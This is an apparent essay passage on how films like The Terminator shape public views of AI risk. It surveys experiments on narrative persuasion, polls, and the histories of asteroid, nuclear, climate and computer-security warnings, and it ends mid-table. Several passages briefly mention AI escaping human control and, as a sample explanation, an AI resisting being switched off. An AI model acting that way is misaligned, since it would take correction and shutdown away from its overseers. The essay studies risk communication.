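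Worry about AI also isn't always about the danger that the films depict. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

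Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, had both concerns. He said his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. The film gave him a way to talk about the danger, and he still worried more about work. But it hadn't given him any idea of what to do, and he said he had no way to control where AI was going.

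## Experiments and surveys on fiction, films and attitudes to AI

A pollster can ask people what they think about AI, but can't observe what the same people would think if they had never seen *The Terminator*. Experimenters can test the effect of fiction on a small scale. They show a story, a film or a phrase to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compare the answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck is probably an effect of what people saw.

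### Whether people keep fiction apart from fact

Yudkowsky's argument about availability assumes that invented events can affect judgements about real ones. Psychologists have tested this with ordinary facts by putting true and false statements into a story and then giving its readers a general-knowledge quiz. A character might wrongly say, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, cite several such experiments, including one that Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues published in 2003. Readers used the false statements as well as the true ones in their quiz answers.

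Those readers took the quiz soon after reading, and many of the stories had familiar settings. David Rapp and colleagues compared fantastic stories with more ordinary ones to see whether a stranger setting would make people more careful. Readers still used what they had read in the fantastic stories, but less often. Appel and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar world may help people keep its contents separate from what they know.

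On this evidence, the time travel in *The Terminator* may make viewers somewhat less likely to believe the rest of it. But a quiz measures whether people repeat a false statement, and Yudkowsky was more worried about films that come to mind even when people don't believe them.

Researchers often attribute the influence of stories to transportation, which means being so absorbed in a story that the real world seems distant. An absorbed reader may be less inclined to argue with what the story implies. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied transportation in 2000 with "Murder at the Mall", a story set in the present day. Later researchers have found little sign that people become less absorbed when a story is labelled as fiction. This suggests that knowing a film is invented doesn't stop viewers from getting caught up in it.

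### Dystopian stories and political violence

Narrative persuasion is a change in belief or attitude caused by a story rather than an explicit argument. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments that tested it with dystopian fiction. The main example was *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes teenagers fight to the death on television. One group read passages from the book and watched clips from the film, while a control group saw nothing. Participants then rated, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), how far various actions would be justified against a government that people see as unjust.

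The table combines the three experiments and covers 550 people. Some differences don't match the averages exactly because of rounding.

| Action | *Hunger Games* group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | +7 |

The story made people slightly more willing to justify every action except the peaceful one. The four increases are statistically significant, but Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach. In the third experiment taken alone, no difference from the control group passed the usual threshold for significance.

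That experiment also had a group that read and watched news about real protests in Thailand. People who had seen *The Hunger Games* found violent protest more justifiable than the news group did, rating it 30 compared with 23. The trivialization charge depends on people dismissing anything they associate with fantasy, and this result is a reason to doubt that they always do. However, participants were making a moral judgement, which a story might affect more easily than it affects an estimate of how likely an event is.

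Jones and Paris also tested the common belief that dystopian stories make people trust politicians less. Average trust was 39 in the *Hunger Games* group and 37 in the control group, not a significant difference. So a story can influence people without having the effect people commonly expect. Confident claims about how *The Terminator* has affected the public could be wrong in the same way.

### A film about a helpful robot

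Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, a service robot helps an ageing jewel thief whose memory is failing. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about journalists who interview a man with a time machine. Afterwards, the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one. They answered again online about two weeks later.

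The robot film raised the clarity rating by 1.00 point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points after two weeks. Willingness to use a robot rose by 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard error was 0.25, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7 points. The experiment was too small to show whether the film had no effect on willingness or raised it by half a point.

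Appel and colleagues nonetheless report an indirect effect on willingness, which they calculate by multiplying three links:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

The film made the idea 1.00 point clearer. Each extra point of clarity went with a 0.38-point better fit between robots and the student's principles, and each extra point of fit went with 0.79 points more willingness. Only the film's effect on clarity was tested by random assignment. The other two links are correlations and could run the other way, since a student who already likes the thought of a robot carer may have spent more time imagining what it would do. Appel and colleagues think that a clearer idea may also put some people off, which would explain why the overall effect was so small.

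The result supports the first half of the preparation claim, that a film gives people a picture of a technology, and the picture lasted at least two weeks. It doesn't show that the picture is accurate, because the students rated statements such as "I could name several chores" and nobody checked which chores they had in mind. Someone who has just watched *The Terminator* might feel just as sure that she understands dangerous AI while picturing an armed android. Appel and colleagues also warn that films in which a new technology is a dangerous product of human arrogance might have more negative effects.

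In an earlier experiment by Appel and Martina Mara, people who read a brief story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In both experiments the researchers chose a sympathetic or harmless robot, so neither shows what effect a frightening one would have.

### The "killer robots" experiment

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter addressed the argument about *The Terminator* more directly by studying opinions on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and news outlets illustrate the subject with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons make the exaggeration charge against the campaigners, accusing them of using popular culture to scare the public.

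Young and Carpenter published their experiment in 2018 and summarized it for general readers on Good Authority, a political-science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

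| What differed between people | Did chance decide it? | Opposition to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The name "killer robots" | Yes | No significant difference |
| Film questions first or last | Yes | No significant difference in the whole sample |
| How much science fiction they had seen | No | Higher among heavy viewers |
| Film questions first or last, among the heaviest viewers | Yes | Higher when the film questions came first |

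Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their opinions in their own words. Only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike autonomous weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves, and that only people who consume a lot of science fiction respond to references to it.

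The absence of an overall effect is informative, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If half the public opposes the weapons, two groups of 500 can differ by about six percentage points through chance alone. Suppose that heavy viewers were a tenth of the sample and that the film questions raised opposition among them by 15 points. The average for the whole sample would rise by only 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. So the questions could affect fans without visibly affecting the public as a whole. But the result for fans would then depend on about 100 people, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

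Neither result fits the claim that films trivialize AI risk. If films made the danger seem silly, reminding people of them should have lowered opposition to killer robots, and heavy viewers should have been the least concerned. But a person can want to ban killer robots because they might shoot the wrong people, without believing that AI could escape human control.

### Why viewing and opinion can go together without an effect

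The heavy viewers of science fiction in Young and Carpenter's survey chose those films, and whatever led them to do so may also have shaped their opinion of autonomous weapons. A made-up example shows how large a misleading gap between heavy viewers and other people can be. Suppose that half of 1,000 people distrust the military, that this half enjoys films in which weapons go wrong, and that films don't affect anyone's opinion.

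| | People | Heavy viewers | Opposed, among heavy viewers | Opposed, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust the military | 500 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Trust the military | 500 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 280 (70%) | 320 (53%) |

Within each row, heavy viewers and everyone else are equally likely to oppose the weapons. Overall, heavy viewers are 17 points more likely to oppose them, because more of them distrust the military. A researcher who hadn't asked about trust couldn't compare people within each row, and might attribute the difference to the films.

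Worry about robots may also lead people to watch films about them, rather than the other way around. People who care about a subject may remember more of the films they have seen, so a list of the titles they recall would partly measure their interest.

The order of the questions, unlike film viewing, was assigned at random. The heaviest viewers were more opposed when the film questions came first, and their taste in films cannot explain the difference because both halves of the sample included people with that taste. This result is therefore better evidence of cause than the link with viewing, though it comes from a small group. However, it shows the effect of being reminded of the films, not of having watched them.

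Jones and Paris measured both an experimental effect and a correlation for one story, *The Hunger Games*. On their index of violent action, people who saw it as part of the experiment scored 7 points higher than people who didn't, and people who already knew the story before the experiment scored 8 points higher than those who didn't. After Jones and Paris adjusted for age and sex, the gap linked with prior knowledge shrank to 6 points, while the experimental effect stayed at 7. Younger people were more likely to justify violence and, presumably, to be fans, so part of the 8-point gap had nothing to do with the story. The remaining 6 points might be a lasting effect of the story or come from some other difference that Jones and Paris did not measure.

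Links between viewing and opinion aren't consistently positive or negative. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults took an online survey about two technologies that don't exist yet, uploading human minds to computers and terraforming (making other planets habitable). They reported how often they watched science fiction on a four-level scale and rated their support for each technology from 0 to 4. After adjustment for age, income, politics and other differences, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. For mind uploading, that amounts to a difference of about 0.9 points between people who rarely watched and people who watched nearly every day.

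Following science and technology news had a stronger link, about 0.4 points per step for both technologies. Other surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI and gene editing too. Many of them will have seen films in which such technologies go badly wrong. The television series *Black Mirror* has shown one uploaded mind kept as a servant and another repeatedly electrocuted.

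Science-fiction viewers thus tend to be more hostile than other people to robot weapons but friendlier to AI in general. If films simply made people afraid of machines, viewers should be more hostile to both. One explanation is that science fiction attracts people who like technology and dislike war. Another is that even a frightening film makes a technology seem exciting and possible. A survey taken at one moment can't show which is right. Citing only the result on weapons, or only the result on AI, gives a misleading picture of the genre's effects.

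### Campaigners and the search for a neutral question

Before the 2018 experiment, Carpenter studied the people who were using the phrase "killer robots". For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed their main events. Such interviews can show how campaigners choose their words and what they hope to achieve, but not whether the public responds as they hope. The campaign was willing to refer to films, and in 2014 its website carried an article by Mary Wareham called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

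In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban was the same whether she named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are frightening, not because of the label. But she thought the label affected media coverage of the campaign. If she is right, a film-like phrase can attract reporters without changing readers' minds, and campaigners who want publicity have a reason to keep using it.

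Her survey also started a dispute about how to measure public opinion. Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Convention that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience". In 2013 Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about such weapons and why, without giving them any scenario, and found that a majority were opposed. The political scientist Michael Horowitz then repeated a version of her question and found 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. But support rose when he told some participants, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that the public conscience condemned the weapons.

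Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz had asked people to assume the advantages were real, but had not asked anyone to imagine robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had done the opposite. She thought that what people say unprompted is the best evidence of what they believe. In her view, Horowitz had measured how far people would set aside their moral concerns when an expert invited them to.

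Horowitz replied on the same blog that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so an unprompted answer may be an instant reaction that changes once politicians start arguing about them. He had left out a condition in which the weapons were worse than others because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He added that Carpenter's plain question wasn't neutral either, because someone who opposes all weapons would say no to autonomous ones regardless of their view of autonomy.

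Carpenter and Horowitz were largely answering different questions. Her method is better for finding out what people already think, and his for predicting how they will respond to an argument. Her complaint about one-sided conditions is still a good one, because his experiment could show that favourable arguments raise support but not whether unfavourable ones would lower it as much.

The same choice arises with AI risk. A researcher who wants to know how often people think of *The Terminator* should ask an open question and count the answers that mention it, because naming the film will prompt people to think of it. To measure how comparing AI risk to the film affects people, she has to present the comparison to some participants and not others.

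### What a direct warning does

The effect of a film reference is easier to judge by comparison with a warning that doesn't refer to films. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Two 2026 papers tested longer warnings.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, for example when a text says that a language model "thinks" rather than that it has mechanisms. They recruited Americans online and analysed 815 responses. Participants answered questions before and after reading one of five packets of articles. Four packets described language models or recommendation systems, with or without human terms. The fifth, which they called "Doomsday", contained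 articles about catastrophic risks, including one comparing AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

The human terms made little or no difference. The Doomsday packet changed some opinions among its 97 readers. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratio. A Bayes factor of 37 means the answers are 37 times as probable if people's opinions changed as they are if nothing changed. A high Bayes factor is strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

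| Opinion after the Doomsday packet | Change | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is good for society | Less positive | About 147,000 for a change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Less confident | About 37 for a change |
| Whether people may lose control of AI | Unclear | Inconclusive |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | Little or none | About 7 against a change |

The result on society is the most reliable, because people answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone. If people were likely to answer the later questions about testing with more doubt, confidence would have seemed to fall even among those who had read nothing. Readers of the other packets answered the same questions, so comparing the groups would help settle this, but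 Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

Articles about catastrophe did not clearly change opinions about loss of control, the part of the worry that most resembles *The Terminator*. A warning can lower someone's opinion of AI without making them any surer whether people will be able to switch it off. Researchers who ask only whether people feel negative about AI would miss this difference.

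The null result for human terms also fits what Carpenter found with "killer robots". In both cases, researchers changed the words but kept the content, and opinions barely moved. A comparison to *The Terminator* may have a larger effect, though, because it brings in a plot as well as a name.

Kestin and Soares (2026) tested a spoken warning in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent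 disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
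| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all about it. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may be chance. The overall rise almost certainly isn't. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares compare the hypothesis that best fits this split with the hypothesis that both directions were equally likely:

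(29/35)<sup>29</sup> × (6/35)<sup>6</sup> ÷ (1/2)<sup>35</sup> ≈ 3,734

The split is therefore about 3,700 times as probable on the first hypothesis. This ratio somewhat overstates the support for the first hypothesis, because Kestin and Soares fitted that hypothesis to the answers after seeing them. The ratio also doesn't show why people changed their answers. They may have found the arguments convincing, or felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. There was no control group that attended a different talk.

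The audience was also unusual, because people who attend a talk about a book with that title are already interested in the subject. They put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

Even so, the pattern is useful for judging film comparisons. Newcomers' views shifted about four times as much as those of people who knew the subject well. If a mention of *The Terminator* affects anyone, it may likewise matter most to people who have never heard the argument, and hardly at all to those who have made up their minds. A survey of people who follow AI closely could then miss the effect.

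### An experiment on the film comparison itself

None of these studies compared people's responses to the same AI warning with and without a film reference. Young and Carpenter reminded people of films but gave them no warning, and Hou and colleagues gave a warning without likening it to a film. An experiment that made this comparison could test the advice Piper, skluug and Yglesias give to speakers.

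Researchers would write a short warning about AI and randomly assign people to read one of five versions:

- The warning alone.
- The warning with a sentence saying that the danger is like *The Terminator*.
- The warning with a sentence saying that it is nothing like *The Terminator*.
- The warning with Yglesias's corrected comparison, which accepts the likeness to Skynet and sets aside the androids.
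- The warning with a comparison of the same length that doesn't involve fiction, such as Piper's to the cigarette company Philip Morris.

The last version is needed because any vivid comparison might make a warning more memorable. If the comparisons to the film and the cigarette company had the same effect, the effect would not be due to fiction.

Participants would then estimate how likely a catastrophe is and rate the writer's credibility. To separate alarm from understanding, researchers would also ask them to explain in their own words why a capable AI might act against the people who run it. Judges who didn't know which version each person had read would score the answers. "It can't finish its task if someone switches it off" would score well, and "robots hate us" would not. The four views of how films affect people predict different results for those who read the film comparison, relative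 to those who read the warning alone.

| View | Belief that the danger is real | Explanation of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Trivialization | Weaker | No clear prediction |
| Exaggeration | Stronger | No better |
| Preparation | Stronger | Better |
| Null view | The same | The same |

If participants believed in the risk more strongly but could explain it no better, that would fit the charge of exaggeration, but it could not prove the charge without a standard for how much belief is justified. Giving participants a chance to act, such as by donating part of their payment to a charity, would show whether those who say they are more worried also act on it. A second survey two weeks later, like the one Appel and colleagues used, would show whether any change lasted.

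Questions about which films people have seen should come in a separate survey some weeks before the warning. Asking them just before the warning would remind every group of the films, and if they came afterwards, people who had just read about *The Terminator* might remember more of what they had watched.

The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold, each group needs about

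*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)<sup>2</sup>

people, where *d* is the difference and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If *s* is one point on a five-point scale, about 250 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of a quarter of a point, like that of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. But one sentence about a film will probably do less than five headlines about extinction. To detect a difference of 0.1 points, each group would need 1,600 people, or 8,000 in all. With 28 people per group, roughly what Appel and colleagues had, researchers could expect to detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

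Testing whether the comparison puts off engineers while winning over voters would take four times as many participants, about 6,400 per group, if each group were half engineers and half voters and the study had to detect a 0.1-point gap between the effects on the two audiences. Researchers could save money by dropping some versions of the warning, or by testing only whether the two audiences respond in opposite directions, since opposite responses would produce a larger gap.

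Even a very large experiment would measure only the effect of a speaker mentioning the film. Most participants in the group that read the warning alone would already know *The Terminator*, and some would think of it without prompting. If nearly all of them did, the groups would give similar answers even if the film had greatly changed how people hear warnings about AI. Researchers could ask that group afterwards what they had thought of while reading. If few mentioned a film and the groups still gave similar answers, that would be much better evidence that the comparison makes little difference.

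## What disaster films did for asteroids, nuclear war, climate and computer security

There are well-known disaster films about asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and computer break-ins, and governments have had to decide what to do about each of these dangers. Their history gives a rough idea of how films affect a whole society, which no experiment can measure. If the preparation claim is right, warnings about these dangers should have been more successful after the films than before. But other things were happening at the same time that could also explain a change.

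### Asteroids

The asteroid example that skluug uses comes from an 80,000 Hours interview with Toby Ord, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. By his account, scientists took the danger to the United States Congress and won support from both parties for a programme to find asteroids. A comet then hit Jupiter, and in 1998 *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about an object on course for the Earth, drew a lot of public attention. Ord says that the astronomers "got a bit lucky" with the comet and the films. He places the political support before the films and does not claim that they created it. He thinks they were the first asteroid films, but *Meteor* came out in 1979 and NBC showed the miniseries *Asteroid* in 1997.

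The astronomer Clark Chapman took part in many of these events, and his *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) gives most of the dates needed to check Ord's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Luis and Walter Alvarez and colleagues argue that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs |
| 1981 | A NASA workshop finds a small but real risk to civilization, but never publishes its report |
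| September 1990 | A House committee directs NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids |
| 1992 | NASA's Spaceguard committee proposes six telescopes, at $50 million plus $10 million a year |
| July 1994 | Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter, and Congress asks NASA for a plan |
| August 1995 | NASA sends Congress a ten-year, $60 million plan and recommends against starting it |
| By March 1998 | NASA's strategic plan includes finding 90% of dangerous asteroids wider than 1 km |
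| March 1998 | Astronomers announce a possible impact in 2028 and withdraw the warning a day later |
| May 1998 | A House subcommittee criticizes NASA for inattention, and *Deep Impact* opens |
| July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens, and NASA announces an office for near-Earth objects |

The target of finding 90% of the large objects is older than the two films, though Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world from killer asteroids* says they "arguably helped convince" some members of Congress to require NASA to meet it. David Morrison, the NASA scientist who chaired the Spaceguard committee, recalls in a tribute to Congressman George Brown that after the comet hit Jupiter, Brown's committee asked for a plan to reach that target. Morrison dates the committee's first request to 1991, a year later than Chapman does, but both dates are well before 1998.

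The films may still have helped prompt action on the target. Chapman says the subcommittee held its hearing just before their release, after the false alarm in March revived its interest. *Deep Impact* opened early in May, so its publicity may have reached the legislators too. That month, a congressional staff member told The Christian Science Monitor, in *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, that there had been "a number of 'fair warnings'". The newspaper then described old craters, flattened forests in Siberia and the comet.

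Spending is a better test of the films' effect than speeches. Before the films, NASA was spending an estimated $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year on the asteroid search, and experts thought the search needed about $4 million. NASA promised to roughly double its spending, but in October 1998 Chapman knew of no increase. In November 2000, the Los Angeles Times article *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that NASA had spent only $2 million a year and was years behind schedule. If these figures are comparable, annual spending rose by at most $600,000 after two hit films and a congressional hearing.

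The comet did not lead to much funding either. Congress asked for a plan before the last fragments had hit Jupiter, but when NASA delivered it a year later, public fascination had faded and a different party controlled Congress. No committee held a hearing on it.

### The giggle factor

Astronomers called the laughter that met their warnings about asteroids the "giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who headed NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, describes it in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). He says that twenty years earlier, people would laugh and ask when an asteroid had last hit anything. He thinks they didn't take the threat seriously because nobody had seen the objects.

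Chapman's history suggests other reasons. Columnists mocked Dan Quayle, then the American vice president, for worrying about asteroids, but they already mocked him about other things. In 1992, weapons scientists held a closed meeting at Los Alamos on how to deflect asteroids. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practise on a real one. Journalists suspected that the weapons scientists needed a new enemy after the Cold War and that the astronomers wanted money for telescopes. People have similar suspicions about AI companies that warn about their own products, and a better film would not remove those suspicions.

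David Levy, one of the comet's discoverers, said that it "killed off the giggle factor", as Big Think reports. But astronomers were still complaining about the giggle factor to the Los Angeles Times six years later, two years after *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out, so neither the comet nor the films had ended it.

Films probably did more for awareness. In early 1993, a poll by the psychologist Paul Slovic found that only 25% of the public had heard of the danger. Chapman thought that few people remained unaware of it after the summer of 1998. He had no second poll, and the comet and the March false alarm had also made headlines around the world, so the films' share of the change is unknown. The films also brought a new kind of suspicion. One Associated Press reporter pursued the idea, which Chapman calls unfounded, that Brian Marsden, the astronomer behind the false alarm, had invented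 it to promote one of the films.

One easily traced influence of fiction is the name of the Spaceguard committee, which came from a survey in a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke. In the novel, people start looking for asteroids after one hits northern Italy.

### *The Day After* and nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. About 100 million of the country's 234 million people watched it, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023). The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, was already well organized. Its members held viewing parties, distributed discussion guides and appeared on hundreds of television and radio programmes. AI safety campaigners have never had both a film that so many people watched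 on one night and a movement ready to recruit from its audience.

On the evening *The Day After* aired, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans, some before the film and some after it. An early version of the study, *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984), lists questions on topics including defence spending, a nuclear freeze, disarmament and the likelihood of war. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report that the film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war. They also found no new crusade against nuclear weapons in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The one surprise was that support for President Ronald Reagan rose, although the film's director had set out to discredit his nuclear policy.

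This may be partly because a film can show a danger without showing which policy would prevent it. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had been based on that view for decades. Supporters of a freeze drew the opposite lesson. Similarly, two people alarmed by Skynet could disagree over whether their country should stop building advanced AI or build it before a rival does.

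Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. But they were also more likely to say they intended to join antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

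These results are compatible, because Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings and intentions, which can change while opinions on defence policy stay the same. They also started earlier. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had heard weeks of argument about the film, so a survey that began then would miss any change the argument had already caused. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in people who had not watched the film, and attributed them partly to the publicity. But news could also have caused them. Three days after the broadcast, for example, the Soviet Union walked out of talks in Geneva on nuclear missiles in Europe.

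In a smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would make viewers less willing to act, because it frightened them without showing a way to remove the threat. The study covered 63 students who answered questions before and after watching, and 316 who did not see it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the film's publicity made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, but less grimly. Most other studies of the film did not find this pattern, so it may be due to chance or to differences between students who chose to watch and those who didn't.

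The panic many people had predicted did not happen. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports that parents surveyed in a random telephone poll the night after the broadcast did not, overall, describe the film as very upsetting. Older children were more upset than younger ones, presumably because they understood more of it. Six months later, a high-school student told the *New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another said he and his friends thought it was a flop and soon tired of discussing it.

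The decade's fear of nuclear war also predated the film. In a master's thesis on the period, Powell notes that Americans' sense that such a war was imminent had peaked in 1982, a year before the broadcast.

William Adams, who worked on the telephone study, later surveyed viewers of *Amerika*, a 1987 television series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. EPPC (1987), an American conservative think tank, published his figures. Before the series, 49% of the sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job, and afterwards 50% of the viewers did. The share who thought military spending was too high fell from 45% to 42%. The article's author had attacked *The Day After* as "nuclear pornography" and had reason to welcome a finding that such programmes change little. But the figures agree with the telephone study of *The Day After*, even though the two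 programmes had opposite politics.

### *The Day After Tomorrow* and climate change

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (May 2004), global warming disrupts North Atlantic currents and brings on an ice age within days. Governments had already signed a climate treaty in 1992 and, in 1997, agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on emissions. The United States had rejected the protocol in 2001 and did not reverse that decision after the film.

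Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate, surveyed American adults after the film's release. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), he reported that people who had seen the film were more worried about global warming and more inclined to act on it than people who hadn't. Too few people had seen the film for it to change national opinion much. As with Young and Carpenter's heavy viewers of science fiction, some of the difference may have existed before the film came out.

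A British study, *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (Lowe and colleagues, 2006), surveyed cinema audiences before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change, and also about unrelated problems such as radioactive waste. But they thought it less likely that climate change would cause extreme events. They had trouble separating the science from the fiction, and although many wanted to act, they didn't know what to do. The study showed these changes only in the short term.

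The British result matters for the dispute about *The Terminator* because one film both raised concern and lowered belief in a particular disaster. A poll could therefore have supported either the preparation claim or the trivialization charge, depending on whether it covered only concern or only extreme events.

### *WarGames* and one president's question

In *WarGames* (June 1983), a teenager looking for computer games breaks into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, traces the film's political effect. Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend of its release. A few days later, at a meeting on another subject, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a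 week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy on protecting government computers and communications.

This is the best evidence in the four cases that a film influenced a government, because the review can be traced to the question, and the question to a particular screening. The link from the review to the directive is less certain. Officials might have written a similar directive without the film, though perhaps later. Computer specialists had warned since the 1960s that outsiders could break into machines connected to telephone lines, and in the summer of 1983, teenagers from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s made headlines by breaking into real computers, including one at Los Alamos.

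The screenwriters had also consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had written one of the early warnings, so the film passed on some expert knowledge. Even so, Reagan didn't have to trust the film. It prompted him to ask a question, which Vessey's staff answered by examining real systems.

A film can change policy more directly by persuading one leader than by persuading the public. A president can order a review without majority support, and the reviewers can correct whatever the film got wrong. Ordinary viewers can't ask a general whether the film is realistic, and even if they become worried, they still have to agree on a policy and get politicians to adopt it. But an effect on one leader also depends on luck. Another president might have watched a different film that weekend, and nobody could have used a survey to predict the question this one asked.

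Reagan responded differently to *The Day After*, which he also saw that year. He later wrote that it had left him greatly depressed, but he kept to his plan to place new missiles in Europe and told reporters that the film contained nothing people didn't already know. He had held views on nuclear strategy for years, but seems to have had no settled opinion about computer break-ins.

*WarGames* contains a second danger, a machine that pursues the wrong goal. The military computer has learned strategy by playing games, and it keeps trying to win after the boy wants to stop, much like the war-playing machine that Wiener described in 1960. Reagan's question led to rules against intruders, but not to a policy on such machines. Specialists in 1983 could show him how someone might break into a computer, but nobody had a machine capable enough for a wrong goal to be dangerous.

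### How AI compares

Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, pointed out that AI and engineered diseases already have films that make them look like threats to humanity. Ord agreed, but wasn't optimistic that other risks would repeat the success with asteroids. If films were the main cause of that success, AI should have been easier, since *The Terminator* came out fourteen years before *Deep Impact*. The table compares the dangers on three other points.

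| Danger | Physical evidence | Expert view | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 1998 | Craters and the impact on Jupiter | Agreed on the risk, divided on deflection | A telescope search for a few million dollars a year |
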